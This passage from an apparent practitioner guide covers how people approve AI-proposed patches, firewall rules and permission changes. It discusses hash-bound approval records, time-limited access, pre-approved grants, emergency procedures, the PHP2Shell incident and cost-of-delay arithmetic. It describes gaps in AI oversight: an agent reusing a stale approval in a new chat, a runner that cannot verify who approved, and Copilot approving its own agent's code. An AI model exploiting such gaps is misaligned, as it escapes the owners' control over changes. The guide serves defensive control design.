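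Backups need to last that long too. Microsoft (2026) offers daily backups of important Entra records, kept for seven days on its standard plan and 30 days on its premium one. In 24 of 31 cases (77 per cent), a seven-day backup from before the change would have expired by the time the quarterly job failed. Saving a separate copy of the old permissions avoids this and costs almost nothing.

No practical log reliably records yearly jobs, such as closing the year's accounts or renewing certificates, so the platform owner has to ask the people who run the services about them.

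### Replacing a credential

When an attacker may have copied a credential, the platform owner can have it replaced in this order:

1. Close the hole through which the attacker could read the credential.
2. Create the new credential while the old one still works.
3. Give the new one to every program known to use the old one.
4. Check in the log that each program has switched, and investigate any remaining use of the old credential.
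5. Disable the old credential and end any sessions that began with it.
6. Delete the old credential once nothing has tried to use it for a set period.

The first step is easy to overlook, but if the hole is still open, the attacker can copy the new credential as they copied the old one.

The fourth step can reveal an attack as well as a forgotten program, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the old credential after the switch. If the log already shows a stranger using it, the owner should disable it at once and accept the outage.

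Disabling a password or key doesn't always end the access gained with it. In Entra, for example, an administrator also has to revoke people's refresh tokens to force them to sign in again. If the system records refused attempts, keeping the disabled credential for a while helps identify forgotten programs that still use it and should get the new one.

### Where current products leave the decision to a person

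Cloudflare's Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation proposes firewall rules. Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent proposes rules for Conditional Access, the part of Entra that controls who may sign in and under what conditions. The table also includes two other Microsoft arrangements for comparison.

| Product | What it may do without a person | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
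| Cloudflare's Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation | Find a flaw, draft a firewall rule and test it on made-up requests | Whether to deploy the rule, unless the customer has authorised Cloudflare to do so |
| Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent | Suggest policies, and create them in report-only mode if an administrator has allowed that | Whether to turn a policy on, for whom, and when to extend it |
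| Microsoft's Identity Risk Reduction Agent | Find users with weak protection and recommend policies | Whether to create the policies, which start in report-only mode |
| Microsoft's managed policy for high-risk users | Run in report-only mode for 30 days, then turn itself on | Whether to turn it on earlier or stop it |

Cloudflare's rules are deliberately narrow. According to Sanderson and colleagues, each one targets details such as the web address and the type of request needed to reach the vulnerable code. If the address pattern is too general, the service proposes no rule. Cloudflare's staff also hold back any rule whose test results are unclear. These limits make a rule less likely to block harmless traffic, but the made-up requests used in testing can't include the unusual ones that real customers send. The customer should therefore run the rule in log-only mode on its own traffic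 before it blocks anything. Techzine reports that the service is so far open only to selected large customers, starting with one application each.

Microsoft's agent lets administrators intervene at more stages. It examines a company's sign-in rules every 24 hours and suggests improvements. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, by default it can't create a policy, even in report-only mode, and it changes an existing policy only if an administrator explicitly approves.

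Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how an administrator can gradually turn on a policy that covers everyone. The agent divides the company's user groups into five phases, from those it predicts the policy will affect least to those it will affect most. The administrator can change the groups and must press a button to start each phase. If the policy blocks more than 10 per cent of sign-ins, the rollout stops and the policy returns to report-only mode.

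That limit is useful, but it can miss a group that the policy blocks completely. Suppose 2,000 sign-ins fall under the policy in one phase, and it blocks all 150 that come from the finance team. That is 7.5 per cent, which is under the limit, so the rollout continues while nobody in finance can work. Early success is also weak evidence, because the first phases cover the groups least likely to have trouble. Before approving the rollout, the administrator should look for any group or program that the policy blocks entirely.

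An optional feature, still in preview, lets the agent create a request in ServiceNow, the change-management program, and carry out the change automatically once someone approves the request there. The request describes the type of policy, the people it affects and the reason for it. But the person who approves ServiceNow requests may not be the platform owner, and may never open the report-only results. A company that uses this feature should send these requests only to people who could have approved the policy in Entra itself.

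Microsoft's newer agents follow a similar pattern. The Identity Risk Reduction Agent, announced in preview in November 2026, leaves emergency accounts out of the policy it recommends for administrators and other powerful users. Another agent investigates accounts that may be compromised, but an administrator has to approve each fix it suggests.

Under the managed policy for high-risk users, by contrast, doing nothing counted as approval. This ordinary Microsoft policy makes people whose accounts look compromised prove their identity again, and sometimes change their password. Marcussen (2026), in *MC1507808*, explains that Microsoft placed it in customers' systems in report-only mode and scheduled it to switch on in the week of 28 October unless an administrator intervened.

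Microsoft had some reason for this, because it had retired an older kind of risk policy on 1 October, and Marcussen expects that many companies lost that protection without noticing. But 30 days is a short trial. It would miss a quarterly sign-in about two times in three, and a small company might not have a single high-risk user that month, so the report would be empty whether or not the policy was harmless. An administrator who had no objection would still have done well to check the emergency accounts and turn the policy on deliberately, with someone ready to help users who got stuck.

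### Reviewing the invoicing firewall rule

This example and its figures are invented. The AI system's rule blocks every request whose web address begins with "/upload". The platform owner runs the rule over the past week's traffic and finds 69,380 matches, of which only 8,900 are invoice uploads.

The other 60,480 come from an outside monitoring program that requests "/upload/status" every ten seconds. If it gets no answer, it sends all the service's customers to a maintenance page. The proposed rule would therefore have taken down the entire invoicing service, including the parts unrelated to uploads. The AI system couldn't have known this, because the monitoring program's settings aren't in the invoicing code.

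The platform owner narrows the rule so that it blocks only requests that send a file to the upload address. In 15 minutes of log-only mode, the new version matches 52 uploads and none of the monitoring requests. An attacker could still get in during those 15 minutes, but both owners accept that risk because the first version would have done so much damage.

The platform owner has confirmed that the rule affects only invoice uploads, and the invoicing owner has approved the interruption. An engineer applies the rule to one of the company's two firewalls with a ten-minute timer, opens a new connection, and checks that uploads fail while everything else works. The engineer then confirms the change and applies the same rule to the second firewall.

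Customers can still email urgent invoices. But the firewall rule doesn't cover email, so the invoicing owner turns off previews for emailed invoices until every server is patched.

### Reviewing the change to the shared role

With both routes closed, the company can put a new key on the invoicing server without exposing the key to the same attack. Before approving the new credentials, the cloud platform owner questions the reporting and archiving owners. Their answers, invented for this example, change the plan in several ways.

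| Owner asked | Question | Answer | What the platform owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | When will the service next use the key? | In 12 days | Asks for a test report today |
| Reporting | How does the service pick up a new key? | Only when it restarts | Adds a restart to the plan |
| Archiving | Does any other program use the key? | Yes, an old backup script | Adds the script to the list |
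| Archiving | Which jobs run less than once a month? | A quarterly job that deletes expired invoices, due in 21 days | Keeps the permission to delete files |

Without the test report, the company might not have learned until 12 days later that the reporting service was still using the old key. The platform owner and a deputy approve the new credentials, and the teams install them in all three services and the backup script. Four hours later, the log shows all four using the new key and no use of the old one. The platform owner then disables the old key and ends the sessions started with it.

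Narrowing the role's permissions is less urgent. The AI system proposes removing four permissions because nothing used them in the last 60 days. One of them lets the role delete files, which the quarterly job needs to do. That job last ran 70 days ago, so the 60-day log doesn't include it. If the permission were removed, the job would fail when it next runs in three weeks, and the company would keep customers' invoices for longer than it promised.

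The problem behind the proposal is still real, because anyone who steals the invoicing server's key can delete the company's archive. The platform owner asks for a revised version that gives the archiving service a separate role with its own key, and lets only that role delete files. The archiving team tests it on a folder of expired sample invoices. The platform owner and the archiving owner then approve the new role and the removal of all four permissions from the shared role. The platform owner saves a copy of the old settings and checks the log for refused requests over the next 31 days.

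## Recording an approval so that it covers exactly one change

A good approval record identifies one change precisely enough for software to reject any other. In the invented invoicing case, the AI system's first firewall rule would have taken down the whole invoicing service, while the version both owners accepted blocks only uploads. If the record contained only "firewall rule for invoice uploads: approved", an engineer could install either version and cite that record as approval.

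### What the record has to pin down

| Item | What the record holds | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | A digital fingerprint of its content | Someone edits the change after approval |
| Targets | The names of the machines, accounts or services | Someone applies the change more widely |
| Approver | An identity that the sign-in system has verified | Someone approves in another person's name |
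| Time limit | A start, an end and a number of uses | Someone reuses an old approval |
| Conditions | Which step the approver accepted, and what must be true first | Someone treats approval of one step as approval of the next |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any length, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. The approval system calculates the fingerprint when the approver decides, and the deployment system calculates it again just before applying the change. If the two fingerprints differ, the deployment system blocks the change.

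The fingerprint covers only what is in the file. A patch that installs "the latest version" of a library has the same fingerprint in March and in May but may install different code, so the file should give an exact version number. With infrastructure as code, the fingerprint should cover the Terraform plan, because the same edited file can produce a different plan once the live systems have changed.

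An open-source design on docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, puts an AI agent's request into a standard form before taking the fingerprint, so reordering the same settings doesn't void the approval. The design also ties the approval to the requesting agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use that approval.

### Edits, wider targets, reuse and early deployment

Edits after approval are often made for good reasons. For example, an owner might approve an 11-line patch, and the AI system might then add a library update to make the program build. GitHub can automatically withdraw an approval when someone adds code to a change, but an administrator has to turn that setting on. Even a spelling correction then sends the patch back to the owner. Showing the owner only the lines that changed since the last approval keeps the second review short.

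A fingerprint of the change alone doesn't stop someone from applying the change to more machines than were approved, because a firewall rule has the same text on one firewall as on forty. The record should also name each machine rather than a group such as "all web servers", since somebody may add machines to the group later.

Reusing approvals has caused trouble in practice. A comment in LM Studio's *src/policy/approvalStore.ts*, which stores approvals for an AI agent, describes a plan that a user approved on Monday and never completed. On Wednesday, the agent could still act without asking in a new chat, because the software looked up the newest approved plan. The developers then gave approvals an expiry time, but according to the comment, this only approximates the right limit, which would be the chat in which the user gave the approval. Until the approval expires, a second chat can still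 use it.

In many companies, merging a patch starts its deployment automatically, so a reviewer who thinks they are only approving code also decides when it reaches customers. A service owner can make both decisions at once, but the record should include both, along with how many servers get the patch first. Records for firewall rules should likewise specify the approved mode, because permission to run a rule in log-only mode is not permission to let it block traffic.

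### The chokepoint remediation playbook

Tenable, which sells vulnerability-scanning software, hosts a collection of AI agents and workflows. The collection includes *Chokepoint Remediation Playbook* (tarhou, 2026), which sets out an eight-stage process that starts with collecting findings and ends with a new scan after the fix.

tarhou's *Chokepoint Finder* (2026) describes an agent that prepares the decision. It groups findings by the action that would remove them, since one patch may fix hundreds, and ranks the actions by how much risk each removes once the higher-ranked ones are done. It then writes a plan that lists the sites in order and carries a SHA-256 fingerprint. A person approves one step of one plan, and that approval is valid for nothing else. The agent has no credentials and can't apply changes. If its evidence is missing, partial or out of date, it puts the change on hold.

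A separate program, the runner, checks each approval against the plan. It refuses:

- a plan that someone altered, or that skipped the earlier checks;
- a larger set of targets;
- an approval that is out of date, already used or meant for another change;
- a later group of sites before there is proof that the earlier group went well;
- simulated results as proof that the fix worked.

A refusal doesn't use up the approval or leave a step half finished, so the owner doesn't necessarily have to decide again after a mistake in the paperwork.

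The playbook requires separate approvals for the fix, opening the change ticket, notifying the security monitoring team, opening a ticket to look for intruders and starting the final scan. tarhou assumes that a mid-sized organisation can make about ten changes a week. If every change involved all five steps, that would mean at least 50 approvals a week, only ten of them for fixes. Opening a ticket breaks nothing, so most organisations could put it in the automatic tier and save the owner's attention for the fix.

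As tarhou acknowledges, the design has a larger gap because the runner "does not authenticate the claimed human identity". If a receipt names the cloud platform owner, the runner checks that the receipt is complete and consistent, but it can't verify that the owner issued it. An engineer, or an AI agent with access to the owner's open session, could have issued it instead. The runner also can't verify that a connected tool did what its receipt describes, which is one reason for the fresh scan at the end.

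To close the identity gap, the company's sign-in system should issue the approval. For the strict tier, the approver should sign in again for each decision, ideally with a physical security key. The sign-in system should then sign the approval with a cryptographic key that neither the AI system nor the engineers who run it can use.

### Access that ends with the approval

The runner works offline, without calling any live system, so a patching tool with permanent administrator rights could apply an unapproved change without the runner detecting it. Removing those rights outside approved hours makes the limit much harder to bypass.

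Red Hat describes how to do this with ServiceNow and its own Ansible, a program that carries out changes on many machines. The change request lists the target systems, the task, the reason, the start and end times, the risk and the owner. ServiceNow triggers Ansible to give administrator rights on the targets to a named account at the approved start time, and to remove those rights at the end time. Ansible then adds the results to the change request. The same method works for cloud permissions and network devices.

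Red Hat's sample code is much looser than the method. It lets the account run any command on the machine, so during the window the account can do far more than make the approved change. If the request leaves the target blank, the code grants the rights on every machine in Ansible's list. A safer version would stop with an error. The job that grants the rights also needs administrator rights, so one powerful credential always exists, and the AI system must not be able to reach it.

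Red Hat leaves companies to decide what happens when a job overruns its window. Stopping a patch halfway can leave a server unusable, so a sensible rule is to finish patching the current machine and not start the next one. Access should end as soon as the work does, because a four-minute job in a one-hour window otherwise leaves 56 minutes in which someone could misuse the account. If the job that removes access fails, perhaps because a machine was offline, the rights stay in place unless the credentials expire by themselves.

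### What the standards and financial rules ask for

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies use. Its basic change control requires an organisation to decide which types of change it controls, review each proposed change with security and privacy in mind, approve or reject it, and keep a record. A stronger version uses software to block every change until the designated approvals arrive and to highlight proposals that have not been approved or rejected in time.

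The catalogue also includes dual authorization, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement selected changes. Both need the skill to judge whether the change about to take effect correctly implements the approved one. A fingerprint can help by showing that the two changes are identical. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. For a similar control on powerful commands, myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* repeats the catalogue's advice to consider the risk of requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response.

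Few organisations have to use these stronger versions. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* lists what the US government expects of the cloud services it buys. It includes the software block only in Class D, which has the most controls of the three classes listed, and does not include dual authorization for changes in any of them.

Companies that handle card payments follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025). It requires every change to a live system to have a description, a reason, a note of the security impact, documented approval by authorised parties, tests, and a way to return to a secure state. Assessors pick recent changes and trace each one to its paperwork. According to WithPCI, an unofficial guide, firewall changes go through the same procedure.

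Two of the card standard's account rules directly support binding an approval to one change. A new or altered account may have only the privileges stated in the documented approval. Each user also needs their own ID, because nobody can tell who acted through a shared one. Shared accounts are allowed only in exceptional circumstances, with management approval and a way to trace every action to a person.

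EU financial firms face the strictest separation of duties. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires them to keep the function that approves a change independent of those that request and implement it. The rule covers software, hardware and security settings, so it applies to patches, firewall rules and permissions. Firms must also document each change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome, and prepare a way to reverse it.

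This goes further than ordinary separation of duties, which doesn't specify who carries out the change. It also differs from NIST's dual authorization, in which the same two people approve the change and carry it out. If the invoicing company were an EU bank, the service owner could approve the AI system's patch, but having the owner's team deploy it would probably conflict with the regulation. The bank could instead have a separate operations team deploy patches. An automatic deployment system that the approver can't alter might also be acceptable, but the regulation doesn't mention this, so the bank should check with its supervisor.

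### Whether the EU AI Act applies

None of these change rules mentions AI. The EU AI Act has an article on human oversight, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, and most security remediation tools probably don't qualify. The article requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can supervise them effectively, and it mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

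A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, or if it is one of certain regulated products or helps to keep one safe. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, reports that AI used solely for cybersecurity isn't in that category. The draft gives the example of a tool that monitors the cybersecurity of energy grid networks. But software that looks for anomalies in the grid's load or shutdown procedures is high-risk, so a tool that does both can't rely on the exemption.

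The rules are less clear for regulated products. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) says the draft names cybersecurity systems as potentially in scope for these products, so a patching tool built into a product such as a medical device needs separate legal advice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

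Even for tools that do qualify, the high-risk obligations for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An ordinary company with an AI patching tool therefore shouldn't expect the Act to supply its approval rules.

### A complete record of a careless decision

Suppose an owner opens a request at 14:05:10 and approves it at 14:05:14. The fingerprint matches, the owner has the authority, and the engineer applies the change within the window. An assessor who checks the change's records will find nothing missing, even though four seconds is too short for anyone to judge a firewall rule.

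NIST calls for qualified people to carry out dual authorization. The PCI Security Standards Council advises, as good practice, that approvers should have the knowledge to understand a change's impact, but its requirement is only that authorised parties approve the change. NIST comes closest to requiring scrutiny when it tells reviewers to explicitly consider security and privacy, but a reviewer can write "impact considered" without having considered it.

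A company can therefore comply fully while its approvers still rubber-stamp changes. The record should at least store when the approver opened the request and the fingerprint of the evidence packet, so that anyone checking later can tell what evidence the approver had and for how long.

### The record for the invoicing firewall rule

All the details here are invented. The record covers the narrowed rule that blocks invoice uploads.

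| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Upload rule, version 2, in blocking mode |
| Fingerprint | SHA-256, beginning 7c1e40b9 |
| Proposers | AI security system (version 1); network's platform owner (version 2) |
| Evidence | Packet fingerprint beginning e20a91d3; a week of recorded traffic and 15 minutes in log-only mode |
| Targets | Firewall A, then firewall B |
| Approver | Invoicing service owner, by security key; opened the request at 13:48, approved at 14:06 on 3 March |
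| Confirmation | Network owner's deputy: the rule matches only invoice uploads |
| Window | 14:10 to 15:10, one use on each firewall |
| Conditions | Ten-minute automatic reversal; on A, uploads fail and everything else works before B starts; previews of emailed invoices stay off |
| Way back | Remove the rule, which is safe only once the patch is live |
| Next decision | 6 March, if the rule is still in place |
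| Result | A confirmed at 14:19 and B at 14:34; the installed rule matches the fingerprint on both |

The platform owner became one of the rule's proposers by rewriting it. They would have been checking their own work if they had also confirmed that the rule affects nothing else, so the deputy repeated the traffic comparison.

The record has two time limits: the window in which an engineer may install the rule, and the date of the next decision. The date keeps a temporary block from becoming permanent because everyone forgot about it.

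If the engineer picks up version 1 by mistake, its fingerprint doesn't match and the deployment system rejects it. Applying the rule to a third firewall, trying again the next morning, and removing the rule once the patch is live each require a new approval.

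## Changes approved in advance and emergency changes

An approval tied to one exact change can't cover a change that nobody has written yet, but some of those changes still need to go through. Blocking an attacking address for an hour is too routine to wait for a person, and closing a hole that criminals are already using may be too urgent. A pre-approved change is a type of change that someone approved once in advance, within stated limits. An emergency change goes ahead under a shortened procedure and gets a full review afterwards.

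### Writing the limits

AWS calls lasting approvals "persistent trust grants". A reviewer approves a pattern once, and the AI agent may then do anything that matches it. AWS points out that this moves human judgement to when the grant is made, so the limits have to be precise. It advises tying each grant to a particular command, resource or range of settings, and making sure someone can inspect and withdraw it. Riskier operations should either be ineligible or need reconfirming at set intervals. AWS rules out wildcard grants, such as "all firewall changes", because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations.

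In this invented example, a network owner lets an AI system block attackers without asking.

| Limit | What the owner allows | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Blocking one internet address from reaching the invoicing service | A broader rule |
| Targets | Firewalls A and B, but never addresses on a list of customers' offices and monitoring programs | An outage the company causes itself |
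| Size | 20 blocks at a time and 100 a day | Small blocks that add up to a large one |
| Hours | Any time except during the month-end billing run | A mistake when the service is busiest |
| Automatic reversal | Each block ends after an hour, and only a person can extend it | A temporary block that becomes permanent |
| Expiry | The grant ends after 90 days | A grant that everyone has forgotten |

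An attacker can also use a grant to harm the company. Many customers of a mobile phone network may share one internet address, so a fake attack from that address could cause the AI system to block all of them. The list of protected addresses should include shared ones.

### The record of results behind a grant

Brockman's advice from August 2026 is to give AI more authority over security alerts in stages:

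1. The AI scans one code repository, or reviews alerts that staff have already resolved. It has read-only access, and a person makes every decision.
2. It comments on pull requests, which are code changes that someone has submitted for review.
3. It sorts live alerts.
4. It closes narrowly defined false alarms by itself.

Starting with resolved alerts is sensible because staff can compare the AI's recommendations with their own decisions before its mistakes can do harm. But even in the last stage, the AI only closes alerts. Changing a firewall can do more visible damage, so firewall changes need their own trial, in which the AI proposes each change and a person decides whether to approve it.

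Brockman recommends moving on "as confidence grows" but doesn't give a number. Simple statistics can help. If a type of change is faulty with probability p, the chance of n changes in a row without a fault is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest fault rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record.

| Changes in a row without a fault | Fault rate could still be as high as |
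|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty good results are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem. The calculation also assumes that the changes are alike and that someone would have noticed any fault. A block that turned away five honest customers could easily go unnoticed, so a person should check some of the apparently successful blocks during the trial.

A company that makes ten such changes a month would need almost a year to reach 100. It could reasonably start pre-approving them sooner if the limits keep each mistake small. Wrongly blocking one address for an hour does little harm, even if one block in 20 is wrong. But a wrong permission change could lock out a whole department, so 20 successes would not justify pre-approving that kind of change.

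### What withdraws a grant

The owner should list the events that suspend a grant when giving it. Good candidates are:

- a pre-approved change causes harm, or someone has to reverse it by hand;
- the AI system gets a new model, new instructions or new tools;
- the targets change, for example because a second service moves behind the same firewall;
- use jumps, say from five blocks a day to 80;
- the person who gave the grant changes jobs.

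Any on-call engineer should be able to suspend a grant, but only its owner should be able to restore it. While the grant is suspended, proposals go through ordinary approval. Someone also has to check the changes already in effect, because suspending the grant doesn't undo them.

### GitHub's Copilot as an approver

In September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot, its AI coding assistant, approve pull requests. An administrator who turns this on is in effect pre-approving a class of changes, because Copilot's approval can satisfy the requirement that changes be approved before merging.

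GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes safeguards on Copilot's approvals. The feature is off by default. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, organisation or repository, and can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone adds code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses.

The main argument for letting Copilot approve pull requests is that people can spend their time on the changes that need human review. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests that a team could let Copilot approve changes to documentation and test data while people keep control of sign-in and payment code. Smith recommends starting with low-risk code and measuring the results before expanding Copilot's role.

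Smith objects that Copilot isn't accountable the way a colleague is when something breaks. A company can partly address this by making the administrator who turned the feature on accountable for everything Copilot approves. That administrator then has a good reason to keep the file list short.

The objection that AI may end up checking its own work is harder to answer. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot could review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The September announcement contains no rule against Copilot approving those pull requests. Under *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, GitHub's guide to an earlier version of the agent, a person who gave Copilot a task could not give the required approval for the result. For the same reason, Copilot should not be allowed to approve its own agent's patches, especially since the FLAWED study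 found models repeating each other's mistakes.

File paths are also a poor guide to the risk of a security fix. Updating a library may change one line in a list of version numbers, but the new version can contain thousands of changed lines. Even changes to test data aren't always safe for Copilot to approve, because they can make a bad patch pass its tests. Until a company has its own results, Copilot's approval is best used as an extra check on security patches, while a service owner still decides.

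### Who may act in an emergency

A company should decide in advance who may declare an emergency and what that person may do alone. The on-call engineer is usually the best choice because they are available and have access. They can work from a short list of prepared steps, such as blocking a web address, switching off a feature, isolating a machine or disabling a stolen key. For anything else, they should phone the owner or the owner's deputy.

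AWS recommends that when no reviewer answers in time, the system should fall back to a safe action, typically blocking the operation. That is right for most changes, but in an emergency the blocked operation may be the firewall rule that would keep attackers out. In that case, the safe fallback is to apply a temporary traffic block that the owner has approved in advance.

Red Hat divides the response into containment, eradication and recovery. Containment limits the danger while no patch exists. If a system is too important to isolate, engineers can disable the vulnerable feature, redirect traffic or add a sign-in check. Eradication means installing the patch. In recovery, automated tests check that the system is healthy before the temporary restrictions are lifted.

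Red Hat warns that once a workaround is in place, teams move on and the patch becomes a lower priority. By the time the patch arrives, weeks later, nobody remembers which systems had the workaround or how to remove it. Red Hat recommends making the patch a required step in the workflow that applied the workaround. A rule waits for the patch to become available, then starts its installation, with a human approval step if the company wants one.

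Emergency changes also need a deadline for the review afterwards. It is reasonable for the owner to check the change by the next working day, and for someone who didn't make it to complete a full review within five working days. The reviewer should ask whether the change was right, whether it was really urgent, whether attackers got in before it was made, and which steps the company should pre-approve. If the deadline passes, the review should go to a manager. The change shouldn't lapse automatically, because that could reopen the security hole.

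### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. Two flaws in it, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that signs of one flaw emerged in 2024. Nobody had shown a practical attack at the time, and PHP's developers couldn't agree on a fix. In 2026, the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation then spent months getting patches to the largest web hosts before the public release.

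The secret came out slightly too early. This timeline combines MoveTheNeedle.news's account with the statements from Amazon and others that Tsai (2026) collected in *PHP2Shell*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October | The flaws' identification numbers leak, and PHP brings its release forward by a day |
| 21 October, about 02:00 UTC | Amazon finds the first of several exploits, and more attempts follow |
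| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patches |
| 24 October | A researcher's decoy server records a successful attack |
| 25 October | Researchers discover a campaign that took full control of 25 servers |

For at least 12 hours, most operators knew about the danger but had no patch. One developer published two temporary settings, one of which blocked the usual kind of file upload. When someone suggested that the other might be enough, a PHP core developer replied that patching was the only mitigation. Because the details were still secret, few operators could test a partial block against the real attack.

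Many therefore went offline, the surest temporary measure. The Dutch government shut down several services, including DigiD, which citizens use to sign in to government websites. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the biggest sites affected. Banks in Japan also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

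The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a more gradual sequence. It advised operators to find the affected systems, start with those exposed to the internet, and install the update. Operators who couldn't install it should try the developer's temporary measures, and consider going offline only if those would take too long.

Once the patches arrived, other steps may have taken longer than approval. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it was installed. A service catalogue listing the software each service uses would have saved some of that time.

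Attackers achieved less than many people feared. Constantin reports that by 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed. The campaign discovered on 25 October did reach systems in a US government-affiliated environment, by combining PHP2Shell with a second exploit. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls in what seems to be the same campaign.

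One explanation Tsai collected is that the attack needs repeated requests to reach the same slot on a server, which is hard when other visitors keep changing the order. Whittaker credits luck and the early patches for large hosts, and warns that many servers remained unpatched.

A fair review should judge the shutdowns by what operators knew at the time, even if some look excessive given how few break-ins there were. On 20 October, operators didn't know how hard the attack would be to carry out on a busy server. The review should also count the damage from hurried patching, such as the NSA outage in November.

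PHP's maintainers handled a third PHP2Shell flaw differently, leaving the fix for a routine release because the flaw required "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). In the meantime, PHP recommended turning off a feature (The Hacker News, 2026). Waiting was a good decision, because a frightening name alone doesn't make a flaw an emergency.

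### Official patch deadlines

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA set the 29 October deadline on 27 October. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June also applies general deadlines to US federal civilian agencies from 7 December 2026.

The response timelines depend on four facts: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack would give them total control. This table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

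| On CISA's list? | Which of the three facts are true | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | At least two | 3 days |
| Yes | One or none | 14 days |
| No | All three | 3 days |
| No | Public access and one other | 14 days |
| No | Public access alone, or automation without public access | 60 days |
| No | Neither public access nor automation | Next major upgrade |

When a listed flaw has a three-day deadline and gives total control, the agency must also check whether someone broke in before the patch.

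A temporary block sometimes extends the deadline. For example, taking a system off the public internet extends the deadline for an unlisted flaw with all three properties from three days to 60. The deadline remains three days for a listed flaw that attackers can exploit automatically and that gives them total control. FedRAMP (2026) stresses that these are maximum times and that cloud providers should act much faster.

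In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also notes that the directive doesn't address flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA lists them. A company most needs its own emergency procedure in those cases.

Past performance supports the firm's doubts. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Verizon's annual breach report, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of listed flaws last year. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days.

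### What an hour of waiting costs

The figures in this example are invented. A company estimates that 3 per cent of patches of a certain kind are faulty, that each faulty patch costs $400,000, and that review catches half of the faulty ones. On average, reviewing a patch saves 0.03 × $400,000 × 0.5 = $6,000.

While the patch waits, the chance of a break-in is 0.2 per cent an hour, and a break-in would cost $2 million. Each hour of waiting therefore costs an average of 0.002 × $2,000,000 = $4,000. The $6,000 benefit of review outweighs this cost only if review delays the patch by less than $6,000 / $4,000 = 1.5 hours. That limit includes time in the queue, so a careful 20-minute review that starts after a two-hour wait does more harm than good.

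The answer changes a great deal with the circumstances.

| Situation | Review saves | Waiting costs per hour | Review pays if done within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch above | $6,000 | $4,000 | 1.5 hours |
| Attackers are using the flaw, so the risk is 5% an hour | $6,000 | $100,000 | 4 minutes |
| A staged rollout cuts the cost of a fault to $40,000 | $600 | $4,000 | 9 minutes |
| A temporary block cuts the risk to 0.01% an hour but loses $500 an hour in sales | $6,000 | $700 | 8.5 hours |
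| A faulty identity change costs $4 million because it takes days to undo | $60,000 | $4,000 | 15 hours |

The temporary block gives the service owner most of a working day to review the patch, which is a good reason to apply the block first. A staged rollout reduces the need for review beforehand, because a fault does less damage before someone stops it. Review after deployment can still help by shortening how long a fault lasts.

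Identity changes usually deserve a longer review because mistakes in them cost more and last longer. But the right delay depends on what the change is for. If nobody has stolen the key, narrowing a role's permissions might reduce the risk by only 0.01 per cent an hour. Waiting costs $200 an hour, and a review is worthwhile if it takes no more than 300 hours, or 12.5 days. If a thief is already using the key and the risk is 50 per cent an hour, a review is worthwhile only if it takes less than four minutes, so the on-call engineer should disable the key at once.

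The hourly risk is the least certain number in the calculation. If it is wrong by a factor of ten, the 1.5 hours become 15 hours or nine minutes. The risk also usually rises once the patch is public. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, about 90 minutes after its patch came out in July. An owner who starts reviewing when the patch is published could use up all 1.5 hours before the most dangerous period begins.

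The calculation also assumes that the patch works. If it closes the flaw only 60 per cent of the time, waiting costs $2,400 an hour, and review is worth the delay if it takes no more than 2.5 hours. These estimates are too rough to decide a single case, but a company can use them to set deadlines for each type of change.

### Timing the invoicing changes

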